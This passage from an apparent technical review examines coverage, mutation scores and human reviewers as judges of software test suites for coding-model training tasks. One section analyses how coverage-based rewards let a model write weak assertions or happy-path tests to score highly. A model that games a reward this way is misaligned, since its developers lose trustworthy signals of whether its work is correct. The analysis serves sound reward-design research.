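p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a fault called Closure-100, 23 of 6,068 tests detect it. That is fewer than one in 250, yet 91% of suites containing a tenth of the pool include at least one of them. The table shows correlations between mutants caught and detection of four faults, as reported by Chen and colleagues. A zero can mean that every suite they drew detected the fault, which leaves nothing to correlate.

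| Fault | Tests that detect it | Suites of 5% of the pool | Suites of 10% | Suites of 20% | Random sizes up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Math-6 | 152 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Lang-51 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

If size explained the relationship, fixing it should weaken the correlation for every fault. For Lang-51 it has the opposite effect.

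Chen and colleagues also object that no developer sets out to write exactly 30 tests, and that the number means little because one test may contain a single assertion and another fifty. A lower correlation at fixed size also doesn't prove that size is the cause. Developers may add tests to raise coverage, and those tests both enlarge the suite and find more faults. Holding size fixed then removes part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

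They proposed instead comparing suites selected by coverage or mutation score with random suites of the same size. For each of the 231 faults, they built suites from the developers' tests, adding a test only if it raised the chosen score, and repeated this 100 times. Selecting tests by either score detected more faults than selecting them at random. For the same number of tests, coverage did at least as well as mutants until no remaining test could raise coverage. Mutants could still identify useful tests after that point, and the best approach was to start with coverage and then switch to mutants.

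They then removed tests from suites that detected a fault, keeping either the coverage or the set of mutants caught the same. Most suites that still caught the same mutants also still detected the fault, but suites that only kept their coverage often no longer detected it. Full coverage is therefore weak evidence that a suite would detect a real fault, and catching every mutant is considerably stronger evidence.

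The argument about size doesn't affect the advantage over random selection, so the scores do give some information about which of two suites is better. But a reviewer of training tasks usually has to decide whether one suite is good enough. The suites are also different, because in a SWE-bench task the many regression tests can produce a high score on the surrounding code even if the few tests of the requested behaviour are poor. A score for only the lines that the reference solution changed would be more relevant, although there may be few such lines.

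### Surviving mutants as wrong programs to look at

The list of surviving mutants is more useful to a reader than the mutation score. Each surviving mutant is an altered version of the program that still passes the suite. Because the alteration is marked, the reader doesn't have to imagine what the suite could miss and only has to decide whether the alteration matters.

Chen and colleagues write that Google's set-up for developers resembles their approach of using coverage first and then mutants, and that Google chose it because it was practical and efficient. Their simulation provides separate evidence that this order is a good one.

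*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that puts surviving mutants in the prompt and asks Llama-3.3, a model from Meta, for tests that would catch them. In one example, the model's first 13 tests for a function that checks whether a date is valid caught 70% of 30 mutants. The survivors included some with a shifted boundary and one that returned True where the original returned a computed answer. A person who knows what a valid date is could tell at once that the mutant returning True needs a test.

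Other survivors are harder to judge, because a mutant that behaves differently from the original isn't necessarily wrong. If the request had been only to "remove the duplicates", without mentioning order, the mutant that inserts values at the front would be a correct program. A suite that catches it would have a higher mutation score but would also reject correct programs. Some tools also mutate text strings, and a test that requires the exact wording of a deprecation warning will catch a mutant that changes it. That raises the mutation score even if the request never specified the wording. Anyone who judges suites by mutation score alone may therefore prefer those with more false rejections.

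### Rewarding a model for a high score

A reward based on either score gives a model an incentive to exploit these weaknesses. *CHORUS* (2026) uses coverage, the simpler reward, to train models to write testbenches, which are programs that feed inputs to a hardware design in simulation. The reward is 0 if the simulator doesn't return a valid coverage report, and otherwise 1 + c, where c is the coverage between 0 and 1. *CovR* (2026) also rewards testbenches for coverage, but only if they have the right format and run successfully.

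Such rewards make sense if the model only has to supply varied inputs and something else judges the outputs. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward and adding coverage where exploration matters. Its main example is fuzzing, in which a tool sends a program many unusual inputs and often just waits for a crash.

When the model also writes the assertions, coverage is riskier. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a small model to write tests for given programs. In their initial design, tests that crashed earned −2, tests that ran but expected the wrong output earned −1.5, and tests that passed earned their coverage. The model came to favour "happy-path" tests, which use ordinary inputs, and neglected boundary conditions. Shi and colleagues responded by replacing the coverage c with

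(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

which makes the last few lines worth more. With α = 3, going from 90% to 100% coverage earns 0.27 instead of 0.10. This encourages the model to reach rare branches, but not to check what happens there.

The initial reward favours weak assertions. Suppose a model's tests reach every line, and the model predicts the exact outputs correctly 80% of the time. Exact assertions then receive an average reward of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. Assertions that check only that the result is not None almost always pass and receive 1. Shi and colleagues do not report that their model learned to write such assertions, but Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, give them as the reason for assigning coverage no weight. This is a design argument that they did not test experimentally.

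A mutation reward removes the incentive to write empty assertions, since those catch almost nothing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, first looked at what an existing test-writing model produced when they asked for 20 tests per problem. The first five accounted for over 85% of the mutants that the whole suite caught. They therefore trained a model to write one test at a time, and scored each test as follows:

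- A test that fails on the original program earns a large penalty and ends the suite.
- A test that passes but catches no new mutants earns a smaller penalty, which grows with the length of the suite.
- A test that passes and catches new mutants earns a reward for them, plus a bonus for specific assertions such as exact equality. The bonus has a ceiling, so that the model can't raise it indefinitely by stacking up assertions.

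For the duplicate remover and its three mutants, this scheme would reward the test on [1, 1, 2], which catches all three. If the model then wrote the test on [2, 1, 2], it would be penalized for redundancy, even though only that test rejects the sorting program. A larger set of mutants would make this less likely, but whether a test counts as redundant always depends on which mutants the tool happened to make.

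On HumanEval+, a coding benchmark with extended test suites, *MIST-RL* caught 74% of mutants with about six tests per problem, compared with 46% for the earlier model with seven to eight. The improvement was smaller when the researchers used the tests to choose the best of ten candidate programs, with accuracy rising by only 3.05%. Many of the additional mutants it caught were evidently not much like the incorrect candidates.

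Huang and colleagues had their model write the whole suite at once. Their basic reward is 0.2 times the share of tests that pass on the reference program plus 0.8 times the mutation score. They add a bonus for short suites and credit each test for the mutants it is the first to catch. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen3.5 model on about 2,100 Python functions, using at most five tests from each suite. Suites that did not run count as zero.

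| Model size | Mutants caught before training | Mutants caught after | Tests that pass on the reference before training | Tests that pass on the reference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 14.5% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 68.8% |
| 9 billion | 19.8% | 54.3% | 38.3% | 64.2% |
| 27 billion | 30.5% | 61.0% | 54.6% | 60.1% |

Training improved both measures at every model size, but among the trained models, the larger ones caught more mutants and wrote fewer tests that the reference program passed. The weights on the two measures may be part of the reason, since catching mutants counts four times as much as agreeing with the reference. If a training pipeline used these suites as they are, a single wrong test would reject every correct program. A developer who has a reference solution can discard the tests that fail on it, but that doesn't remove tests that are too strict for other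 correct solutions.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over from mutants to human mistakes. On CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition problems, they replaced the mutants with contestants' incorrect submissions. The 4-billion-parameter model's tests rejected 12% of these before training and 45% after, compared with 32% for the same model trained with MIST-RL. This is better evidence than a higher mutation score, because they trained the model to raise that score. Some of the gain probably comes from writing valid tests at all, since only 14% of the untrained model's tests passed on a correct program.

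### Requirements that the code leaves out

Code coverage and mutation scores are both based on the code as written. If the programmer forgot a requirement, there is no code for it that the tests could run or a mutation tool could change. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted version of a list without modifying the original. A test that checks only the returned list can run every line without checking that the original list is unchanged.

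Suppose the reference program sorts the original list in place and returns it, when it should sort and return a copy. If the program did make a copy, a mutant without that step would pass a suite that checks only the order of the values, revealing the missing test. The faulty program has no copying step to delete, so the same suite can have full coverage, catch every non-equivalent mutant and still accept this fault in every program it scores.

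Rewards based on these scores make the omission worse. A test that keeps a copy of the input and asserts that the function left it unchanged would fail on the faulty reference. MIST-RL would penalise the model for writing this test and end the suite there, and Ockhamareto would give the test negative credit, so the model would learn to avoid the one test that reveals the fault.

Coverage and mutation scores can also be perfect when a repair to real software is incomplete. If an issue report describes three symptoms and the developers' patch fixes two, tests for those two can run every changed line and catch every mutant of the patch. To notice the third, a reviewer has to start with the report, or with documentation that describes behaviour no test checks, and look for a test of each behaviour it requires.

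## Experiments in which people judge tests

Researchers have measured how well people judge tests by giving them tests or programs with known faults and checking their answers against those faults. Most of these experiments involve a single function or class and last an hour or two. In everyday work the faults aren't known in advance, and developers have to decide for themselves when a suite is good enough.

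### How developers decide that they have tested enough

Aniche, Treude and Zaidman (2021), in *How Developers Engineer Test Cases*, recorded 13 developers, with an average of ten years' professional experience, thinking aloud while they tested a string-handling function of 24 to 29 lines. The developers took ideas for tests from the documentation, the code and their own understanding of what the function should do, and kept adding tests until the suite met some adequacy criterion. About half of the 72 developers who answered a follow-up survey said they use coverage tools frequently or all the time to get ideas for further tests.

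The developers stopped testing at very different points. Six of them tested the same function, which pads a string on the left to a given length. Five wrote 7 to 12 tests each, and each of their suites caught 88% of the mutants. The sixth finished after 20 minutes with four tests, which covered half of the branches and caught 35% of the mutants once the researchers disabled a failing test. This developer had only a year of experience, but so did one of the other five.

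At some point, seven of the 13 participants were unsure what the function should return, ran it, and accepted its output without checking the documentation. After a failed test, one of them said, "Oh, this is what the method should return." In the survey, 63% said they never or rarely treat a program's current behaviour as correct when the documentation doesn't cover the case. The two situations differ a little, but the habit seems more common than developers think. A test written this way cannot expose a fault in the output it copies. If somebody writes tests for a training task by running the reference solution, other solutions will have to reproduce any mistakes in its output to pass.

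In *Shaken, Not Stirred*, Brandt, Khatami and colleagues (2024) studied whether maintainers accept tests that somebody else proposes. They used a tool that changes a project's existing tests so that they run new code, and records the program's current output as the expected result. They chose one promising test for each of 39 open-source Java projects, edited about half of the tests by hand, and submitted each as a pull request with a description of the coverage it added. The maintainers accepted 19 and closed 13. These decisions are evidence of what maintainers want in a test suite, but they do not show how accurately maintainers judge tests, because the programs had no known faults to compare the decisions with.

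### Telling correct tests from faulty ones

Many older test generators also base their tests on the program's existing behaviour. They choose inputs, run the program, and turn the outputs into assertions, so if the program is faulty, the fault ends up in the tests. For example, given the duplicate remover that sorts, a generator might write a test that requires [1, 2] on the input [2, 1, 2]. The faulty program would pass this test even though the requested program would fail it. Somebody who knows what the program should do has to notice that the expected value is wrong.

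Honfi and Micskei (2017), in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, asked 54 graduate students to judge generated tests. Thirty worked on NBitcoin, a Bitcoin library, and 24 on Math.NET, a numerical library. The researchers put three faults into each project, generated tests from the faulty code with a Microsoft tool, and selected 15 tests per project, three for each of five methods. The students saw each test next to a comment describing what the method should do. They could read, run and debug the whole project, and had about an hour to mark the 15 tests as correct or wrong.

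The median student misjudged 33% of the tests that encoded a fault and 25% of the correct ones. Only two of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly, and each test was misjudged by at least one student. The table shows averages for the two projects.

| Project | Faulty tests marked wrong | Correct tests marked correct | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBitcoin | 77% | 80% | 147 seconds |
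| Math.NET | 60% | 77% | 114 seconds |

The students may have found fewer faulty tests in Math.NET because its faults were outside the class they were testing, so they had to trace a wrong result through other code. But the projects differ in many other ways, and different students worked on each.

Wrongly marking correct tests as faulty matters more when faulty tests are rare. Suppose one test in ten encodes a fault. At the Math.NET rates, a student who reads 100 tests would flag 6 of the 10 faulty ones and about 21 of the 90 correct ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged tests would be faulty. A developer who deleted all the flagged tests would lose about 21 correct tests and keep 4 faulty ones.

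Some of the mistakes came from gaps in the written description. One Math.NET method relies on factorials, which overflow for numbers above 170 according to the documentation, but the documentation doesn't explain what the program does then. The program returns infinity, as it does elsewhere in the class. Many students marked a correct test of the number 171 as wrong, probably because they expected an error. In NBitcoin, a correct test checked for an error that the method's own comment doesn't mention. The documentation of another method it calls implies the error. More students got this test wrong than right.

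A majority vote among these students would therefore have rejected a correct test. Extra reviewers can catch each other's slips, but they don't help when most misread the requirements the same way. Honfi and Micskei report a similar pattern in an experiment by Pastore and colleagues (2013), who recruited people on a crowdsourcing platform to check tests against the documentation. The crowd could identify wrong assertions but misclassified several harder cases.

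Careful reading also takes time. Honfi and Micskei found that students needed about two minutes per test. At that rate, a reviewer would spend more than an hour and a half on a SWE-bench task with the median number of regression tests. The students did get faster as they learned the code, but some spent only seconds on the last few tests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these students had understood the class under test by then or were just tired.

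### Checking assertions written by language models

Developers now often ask a language model for tests. A model can use the documentation as well as the code, so it doesn't have to copy the expected results from the program's output. But *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, still treats writing correct assertions as a central challenge, because generated assertions can match the behaviour of faulty code.

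*How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025) describes students who tested programs with help from ChatGPT. Every student who asked for an entire suite in one prompt had to correct some of the tests, usually by changing a wrong expected value. ChatGPT's ideas about what to test were generally sound. A wrong expected value is easy to notice if the program is correct, because the test fails. If the program makes the same mistake as the test, the test passes and nobody has a reason to look at it.

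Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how well people notice such mistakes by reading. For each of 26 short Python functions, they used one correct and one incorrect assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each assertion described a general relation between the function's input and output, so a test could apply it to any input. An assertion counted as incorrect if it failed on at least one correct output, so using it in a training suite could cause a false rejection. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged about ten assertions. They could see the function and its description, and the researchers told them to assume that the function was correct.

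The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. The largest gap was for a function that returns the sorted, distinct values that two lists have in common. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion rebuilds the answer from the first list but does not remove the duplicates, so it requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion called it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

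Part of this gap comes from a general tendency to accept assertions. For a function that matches parentheses, participants tended to reject them instead, with 82% rejecting the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepting the correct one. Overall, they accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Half of the assertions were correct by design, so an accepted assertion had about a 59% chance of being correct, compared with 50% for one picked at random. A pipeline that relied on one such reader per assertion would gain very little.

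Participants reported about the same confidence, roughly 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong. Asking reviewers how sure they are and rechecking only the doubtful cases would therefore not help. Time was slightly more informative, since participants who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

Accurate plain-English explanations of each assertion did not significantly improve participants' accuracy, although Kaufman and Murali had expected them to help. Participants made more mistakes when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions than when it was accurate. These incomplete explanations also made participants more confident than having no explanation.

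In a smaller study, ten more people thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. They often compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This works when the assertion plainly lacks a condition that the description mentions, but it is less useful when the logic is subtly wrong. They judged the assertion incorrect in 29 of the 50 cases, and in 18 of these they worked through an example on which it would fail. They usually did this to confirm a suspicion they already had. Reviewers may therefore never try the example that would show a plausible assertion to be wrong. Requiring them to work through an unusual input for every assertion might help, although the experiment did not test this.

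The assertions came from models several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but those that remain could be harder to see.

### Repairing a generated test suite

In practice people can also change the tests they read. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, with 49 and 48 participants, mostly students. Each participant had an hour to test a Java class that contained five injected faults. Some wrote all their tests by hand. Others started with a suite from EvoSuite, a generator that aims for high branch coverage and records the class's current behaviour in its assertions. Those who started with an EvoSuite suite had to find and correct the assertions that recorded faulty behaviour.

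EvoSuite achieved the coverage it was designed for. In the first experiment, its users covered 85% of the branches of Option, a class that represents a command-line option, while people who wrote tests by hand covered 21%. EvoSuite's users did not find significantly more faults than the other group in any class. The table shows averages per person. A fault counts as found if at least one test passes on the correct class and fails on a version with that fault.

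| Experiment and class | Faults found, EvoSuite | Faults found, by hand | Tests that reject the correct class, EvoSuite | Tests that reject the correct class, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Option | 0.4 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 1, Rational | 2.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 1, DocType | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2, Option | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| 2, Rational | 1.9 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 2, DocType | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
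| 2, ArrayIntList | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

With only 6 to 12 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference. But the generated inputs were clearly not the main problem. Fraser and colleagues calculated how many faults the initial suites in the first experiment would have exposed if somebody had corrected every wrong assertion. They got 3.0 for Option, 2.9 for Rational (a class for fractions) and 2.6 for DocType (a class for part of an XML document). For Option, people found about an eighth of the faults that the initial suite could have exposed with correct assertions.

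Participants also kept bad tests. In the first experiment, a configuration error made EvoSuite produce misleading tests for DocType, in which the expected result was a failure to load another class. None of the participants noted the problem. They deleted some of the tests but spent much of their time trying to make the rest usable, and few added many of their own. Fraser and colleagues concluded that testers tend to stay close to the suite they start with, even if it is very poor. People who review training tasks also start from an existing suite, so they may do the same.

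The participants had a better opinion of the process than the results justify. In the exit survey, they agreed that confirming an assertion is easier than writing one, and they thought EvoSuite chose good assertions, though too many. Yet in the first experiment, the number of tests that would reject the correct class stayed roughly constant throughout the hour. In the second, some participants reduced it.

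People also made mistakes when they wrote tests by hand. In the second experiment, people who tested Rational by hand wrote 23 tests on average, of which between nine and ten would have failed on the correct class. A training pipeline with a reference solution would discard most of these incorrect tests, but the participants had no correct program to run and relied on the documentation and their own judgement.

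Panichella, Panichella and colleagues, in *The Impact of Test Case Summaries on Bug Fixing Performance*, suspected that people did badly because generated tests are hard to understand. They built a tool that adds comments to such tests, describing the class, the share of its statements that each test runs, the values that each assertion checks, and the conditions in the code that the test exercises. Thirty people, seven of them professional developers, then tested and repaired two of the classes that Fraser and colleagues had used, with the same faults. Each person had 45 minutes per class and had comments for only one of the two.

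The median participant fixed three of the five faults in ArrayIntList, a list of whole numbers, with the comments and two without them. For Rational, the medians were four with the comments and two without. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants also found the commented tests easier to understand, with 46% rating them as highly comprehensible, compared with 15% for the tests without comments.

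This result does not necessarily contradict the experiment in which explanations of AI-written assertions did not help. Panichella and colleagues measured how many faults people fixed in the program, and their comments explained both the code and the assertions. A person who understands the class better can find a fault by reading it. People's final test suites had about the same coverage with and without comments, and their mutation scores did not differ significantly. The experiment is good evidence that the comments helped people repair code, but it doesn't establish that they made people better at judging a test suite.

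### Tests that trigger a fault and still pass

A test can run the faulty code and produce a wrong output but fail to check the part that is wrong. Baral and Offutt call such a test blind in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*. To find blind tests, they replaced the assertions in each test with a check of everything the program printed. If the original test passed and the stricter version failed, the original was blind. The table shows how many times a test triggered a wrong output and how many of those it missed. In the last three studies, a test can count once for each of five faults.

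| Who wrote the tests | Program | Wrong outputs triggered | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and professionals | Described by diagrams of its behaviour | 93 | 28 (30%) |
| Students in 23 teams | Scheduler for retaking quizzes | 27 | 19 (70%) |
| Students in the same course, another term | Calendar | 163 | 47 (29%) |
| Professionals in 5 teams | Scheduler for retaking quizzes | 14 | 13 (93%) |

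Baral and Offutt report 39% for the calendar and 95% for the professionals because they weight each fault equally. The calendar's figure is lower in the table because 63 of the 163 cases came from its most frequently triggered fault, a crash on invalid input, which the tests caught every time.

Some testers checked too little of the output, and one wrote no assertions. Others checked the right part but expected the wrong value. One fault in the calendar made August 30 days long, and some students copied the 30-day month into their tests. Others misunderstood the requirements. The scheduler was supposed to extend a deadline if classes were suspended for a week, and one tester wrote a test for that situation but still expected the original deadline. Some testers believed their job was to confirm that the code ran without crashing.

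A reader can catch an assertion that checks too little by comparing it with the full output. The mistake in the copied calendar is harder to catch, because the assertion is thorough and matches the program's output. The reader has to count the days or already suspect a problem to see it.

### Whether professionals would do better

Most participants in these experiments were students, but the results give little reason to expect professionals to judge much better. Kaufman and Murali found no relation between accuracy and experience with programming, Python or writing assertions. Programming experience had no significant effect in the experiments on classifying generated tests and on test summaries. Among the students who classified tests, those with one to two years of industrial work recognised 73% of the correct tests, compared with 84% for those with less than six months. In Baral and Offutt's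 first study, full-time testers missed 9 of the 17 wrong outputs they triggered, and undergraduates missed 4 of 30.

These comparisons are too small to show that experience makes people worse. The 14 wrong outputs in the study of professionals came from only 14 tests, which volunteers had written. Few participants in any of the experiments had more than ten years of experience, and almost none knew the code beforehand. A maintainer who has worked on a project for years may well do better. But people who are new to the code are a realistic comparison for a company that hires reviewers to check thousands of tasks from thousands of projects.

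Other features of the experiments probably made the task easier than reviewing a real suite. The programs were small enough to understand in an hour, unlike a SWE-bench codebase. Participants also knew, or could guess, that some of the tests or programs were wrong, and in the experiment on AI-written assertions, half were. A reviewer who expects nearly every test to be correct may read less carefully. But a paid reviewer can take longer than two minutes, consult colleagues and run other programs against the suite. Most participants had neither the time nor the material to do this.

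The effect of injected faults on the results is harder to determine. Fraser and colleagues chose their faults from mutants that ranged from easy to hard to detect, and Honfi and Micskei based theirs on common types of programming mistake. Four of the five faults in the calendar were also artificial. The faults in the quiz scheduler arose naturally during development, and testers triggered and caught fewer of them. That could be because of the kind of fault or because the scheduler is a more complicated program.

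### Noticing that a test is missing

Nearly all of these experiments measured whether people can judge a test they are shown. A reviewer judging whether a suite will accept wrong programs also has to notice missing tests, and there is much less evidence about whether people can do this.

The experiment on AI-written assertions comes closest to measuring this. Participants rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For correct assertions, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.18 with a mutation-based measure of how many wrong versions of the function each assertion would catch. If the two measures followed a normal distribution, the higher-rated of two correct assertions would catch more wrong versions about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People use rating scales differently, which lowers the correlation, so one person comparing two assertions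 side by side might do somewhat better. On average, participants rated correct assertions 2.7 for completeness and incorrect ones 2.4.

The quiz scheduler provides indirect evidence, because its testers had to think of the inputs themselves. The 23 student teams faced five faults each, making 115 combinations of team and fault. Tests triggered a wrong output only 27 times, so in at least 88 combinations the team had no test that could have exposed the fault, however good its assertions were. The students had used the scheduler in their course and had written requirements for it. But they didn't know it contained faults, their grades didn't depend on the quality of the tests, and Baral and Offutt thought some had made little effort.

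In the calendar, only six of 184 tests triggered the fault in August. Not testing August may have been reasonable, because a tester who has seen March and May displayed correctly has little reason to suspect it. A developer in the think-aloud study by Aniche and colleagues reasoned similarly. According to the documentation, the function would treat an empty string like a missing one, so this developer tested only one of the two and never checked that the program treated them alike. Both cases are examples of the uniformity hypothesis.

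None of these experiments gave people a request and a finished test suite and asked them which wrong programs the suite would accept. An experimenter could test this by asking people to make predictions about a set of programs they cannot see, then running the suite on those programs.

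## Specifications inferred by machine and checked by people

A reviewer needs some idea of what a test suite should check to notice a missing test, and often nobody has written that down in detail. Specification mining infers a specification from a program's runs, code or documentation, and a person then compares the inferred rules with the intended behaviour. This should be easier than thinking up every rule unaided, but it only works if the rules do more than restate the program and people can tell which are right.

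### Properties that no run has contradicted

Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe a tool that infers invariants. These are properties that hold whenever a program reaches a certain point, such as the end of a function. Daikon works as follows:

1. Add instructions to the program that record the values of its variables at the start and end of each function.
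2. Run the program, usually on its test suite.
3. List every property that Daikon can express about those variables. It has 75 kinds, such as "x is never zero", "x is at most y" and "this list is sorted".
4. Compare each property with all the recorded values, and discard it if a single run contradicts it.
5. Report the properties that are left, except those that follow from others or could easily have held by chance.

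The table applies steps 3 and 4 to the requested duplicate remover.

| Candidate property | After the three original tests | After adding [2, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is not empty | Discarded because of [] | Discarded |
| The output is shorter than the input | Discarded because of [] | Discarded |
| No value appears twice in the output | Kept | Kept |
| Every value in the output is in the input | Kept | Kept |
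| The output is sorted | Kept | Discarded |
| The input is sorted | Kept | Discarded |
| The output has at most two elements | Kept | Kept |

After the original tests, five properties remain. Two are part of the request, and the other three hold only because of the inputs chosen. With only three short lists, Daikon's check for chance would probably suppress some of these. But that check estimates how likely a property would be to hold on random inputs, and people don't choose test inputs at random. If somebody wrote a hundred tests and listed the input values in ascending order each time, "the output is sorted" would look very well supported.

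Now suppose the program under test is the one that sorts. "The output is sorted" is then true of every possible run, so no additional test input can disprove it, and only the request contradicts it. A reviewer who accepts the property makes the program's fault part of the specification. If the reviewer rejects it, they learn that the suite needs a list whose values first appear out of order, whichever of the two programs produced the runs.

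In a similar example from Ernst and colleagues, Daikon reported that the elements of a stack were never null (Java's marker for a missing value). The stack class has no such requirement, but its test suite never put a null on the stack. Ernst and colleagues recommend showing programmers such properties anyway, because these properties expose a weakness in the suite. Similarly, "x > 0" may mean that no test used zero or a negative number.

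A static checker, which analyses code without running it, can remove many of the accidental properties. Nimmer and Ernst (2002) gave one specifications inferred from small test suites and found that these contained nearly everything it needed to prove that the programs met them. For the duplicate remover, such a checker could refute "the output has at most two elements", but it could not refute "the output is sorted" if the program sorts. The proof shows that the specification matches the code, but the reviewer wants to know whether either matches the request.

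### Rules about the order of calls

Some requirements concern the order in which a program calls a library. A server, for example, has to create a socket (an endpoint for network connections), prepare it, accept connections and finally close it. In 2002, Ammons, Bodík and Larus, in *Mining Specifications*, described how to infer such rules:

1. Record every call to the library, with its arguments and result.
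2. Link each call that produces a value to the later calls that use it. If one call returns socket 7 and another closes socket 7, the two belong together.
3. Extract small groups of linked calls and replace the particular values with symbols, so that sockets 7 and 10 look alike.
4. Fit a state machine to these groups, with a weight on each transition for how often it occurs.
5. Remove the rare transitions and have a person inspect what is left.

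Daikon discards a property after one violation, whereas this method tolerates a few. *Specification Mining*, the project's web page, describes this as taking a "vote" on common behaviour. If a server occasionally fails to close its socket, the miner can still learn that the socket should be closed.

The vote fails if too many programs make the same mistake. Ammons and colleagues tried to infer a rule about copying and pasting in the X11 windowing system. A program that claims ownership of the selected text must pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim. Several of the programs they ran broke this rule, and the miner did not find it when trained on all of them. An expert therefore started with one program's trace and added others one by one, inspecting each trace that the current specification rejected.

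The specification accepted four of the 15 further traces and rejected 11. Only two of the rejected traces came from programs with bugs. Six came from correct programs that were rejected because the specification was too narrow, and three from programs that used the mechanism for another legitimate purpose. The expert could tell these cases apart because an English manual stated the rule, and the final specification matched the manual closely. The comparison also showed that the manual should have mentioned the three exceptions.

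Even a perfect set of traces would leave some judgement to the expert. Ammons and colleagues cite a theorem by Gold, which implies that a learner shown only correct examples cannot reliably identify rules of this kind. Any finite set of examples fits both a general rule and a narrower one that allows little beyond those examples. For instance, the three tests for duplicate removal fit both "keep the order of first appearance" and "sort".

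Developers who train a coding model have thousands of its programs to run, and can infer the intended behaviour by taking a majority vote among the programs' outputs. This would work if the model's mistakes were rare and varied, but if most of the programs shared a misunderstanding of the request, the inferred specification would include it.

### Conditions taken from comments

Comments and manuals are a better source for a reviewer because they can contradict the code. Earlier tools could use only comments in a fixed format. JDoctor, for example, reads the tags in Javadoc (the standard comments on Java methods) that describe a method's parameters, result and errors, and ignores ordinary prose. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (Paul and Holmes, 2026) reports that Endres and colleagues have since shown that language models can translate Javadoc into executable postconditions, which are conditions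 that must hold when a function returns.

Given the request to remove duplicates and keep the order of first appearance, a model might write these three:

```python
assert len(set(result)) == len(result)
assert set(result) == set(items)
assert result == sorted(set(items), key=items.index)
```

The three conditions state that no value appears twice, that the result has the same values as the input, and that the values are in order of their first position in the input. The program that sorts the values meets the first two conditions on every list of numbers, so a reader could confirm that both match the request and still approve a specification that accepts the wrong program. A hasty reader might reject the third because it contains the word "sorted", although it is the only one that rules out sorting the values themselves. All three use Python sets, so they crash on a list of lists and would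 reject a correct program that handles such input.

Some tools try to filter out bad specifications by checking them against tests. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes one for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In a small usability study, seven master's students succeeded in 18 of the 21 tasks they did with the tool. Each task came with tests that would pass only if the specification was correct.

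In practice, the tests themselves may be in doubt, and a specification that has to agree with them cannot reveal what they leave out. For example, the specification "the output is sorted, has no repeated values and has the same values as the input" would pass the tests, because all three original expected outputs follow from it.

### How well people check inferred properties

In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues asked 30 students to judge properties that Daikon had inferred for three Java classes (a stack, a matrix and a polynomial). Eleven were graduate students and 19 were undergraduates at another university. Each student spent 20 to 25 minutes studying one class and writing five invariants for it. They then had 35 to 60 minutes to mark 84 to 127 inferred properties on paper as correct or incorrect.

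The researchers ran large numbers of random tests to find out which properties were incorrect. Three of the researchers then looked for a counterexample to every property that the tests had not disproved. The table shows the average share of properties that students classified correctly.

| Class | Group | Correct properties | Incorrect properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Graduates | 91% | 56% |
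| Matrix | Graduates | 76% | 74% |
| Polynomial | Graduates | 71% | 46% |
| Stack | Undergraduates | 75% | 41% |
| Matrix | Undergraduates | 69% | 60% |
| Polynomial | Undergraduates | 68% | 55% |

For the stack, 65% of the properties were correct before review. If an undergraduate judged every property at the rates in the table, about 70% of the properties they accepted would be correct, so the review would achieve very little. An earlier study concluded that removing incorrect properties was relatively easy, but its participants had the help of a static checker.

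The researchers told these students to assume that the program was correct and to decide only whether each property always held of the code, so the students did not have to judge intent. The researchers also left out all the inferred preconditions, which state what must be true when a method is called, because a tester cannot know how the method's author meant people to use it. A reviewer who must also compare each property with what somebody wanted has a harder job.

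Some of the recorded mistakes might not be mistakes for such a reviewer, though. Some of the properties that over 80% of students misjudged were about methods that return a special value to signal an error. For the stack, Daikon inferred that reading the top element returns null exactly when the stack is empty. That is false, because a program can put a null on the stack and read it back. But the author may well have intended the property to hold, so students who wrongly accepted it as true of the code may still have judged the intention correctly.

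Staats and colleagues could not predict which students would do well or which properties would be hard. Grades, years of programming, confidence and the length of a property each had a correlation of at most 0.3 with accuracy. In most groups, however, the students who were right about the hardest properties also tended to score best overall. A company hiring reviewers might therefore learn more from testing candidates on properties with known answers than from reading their CVs.

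### Validating a complete specification

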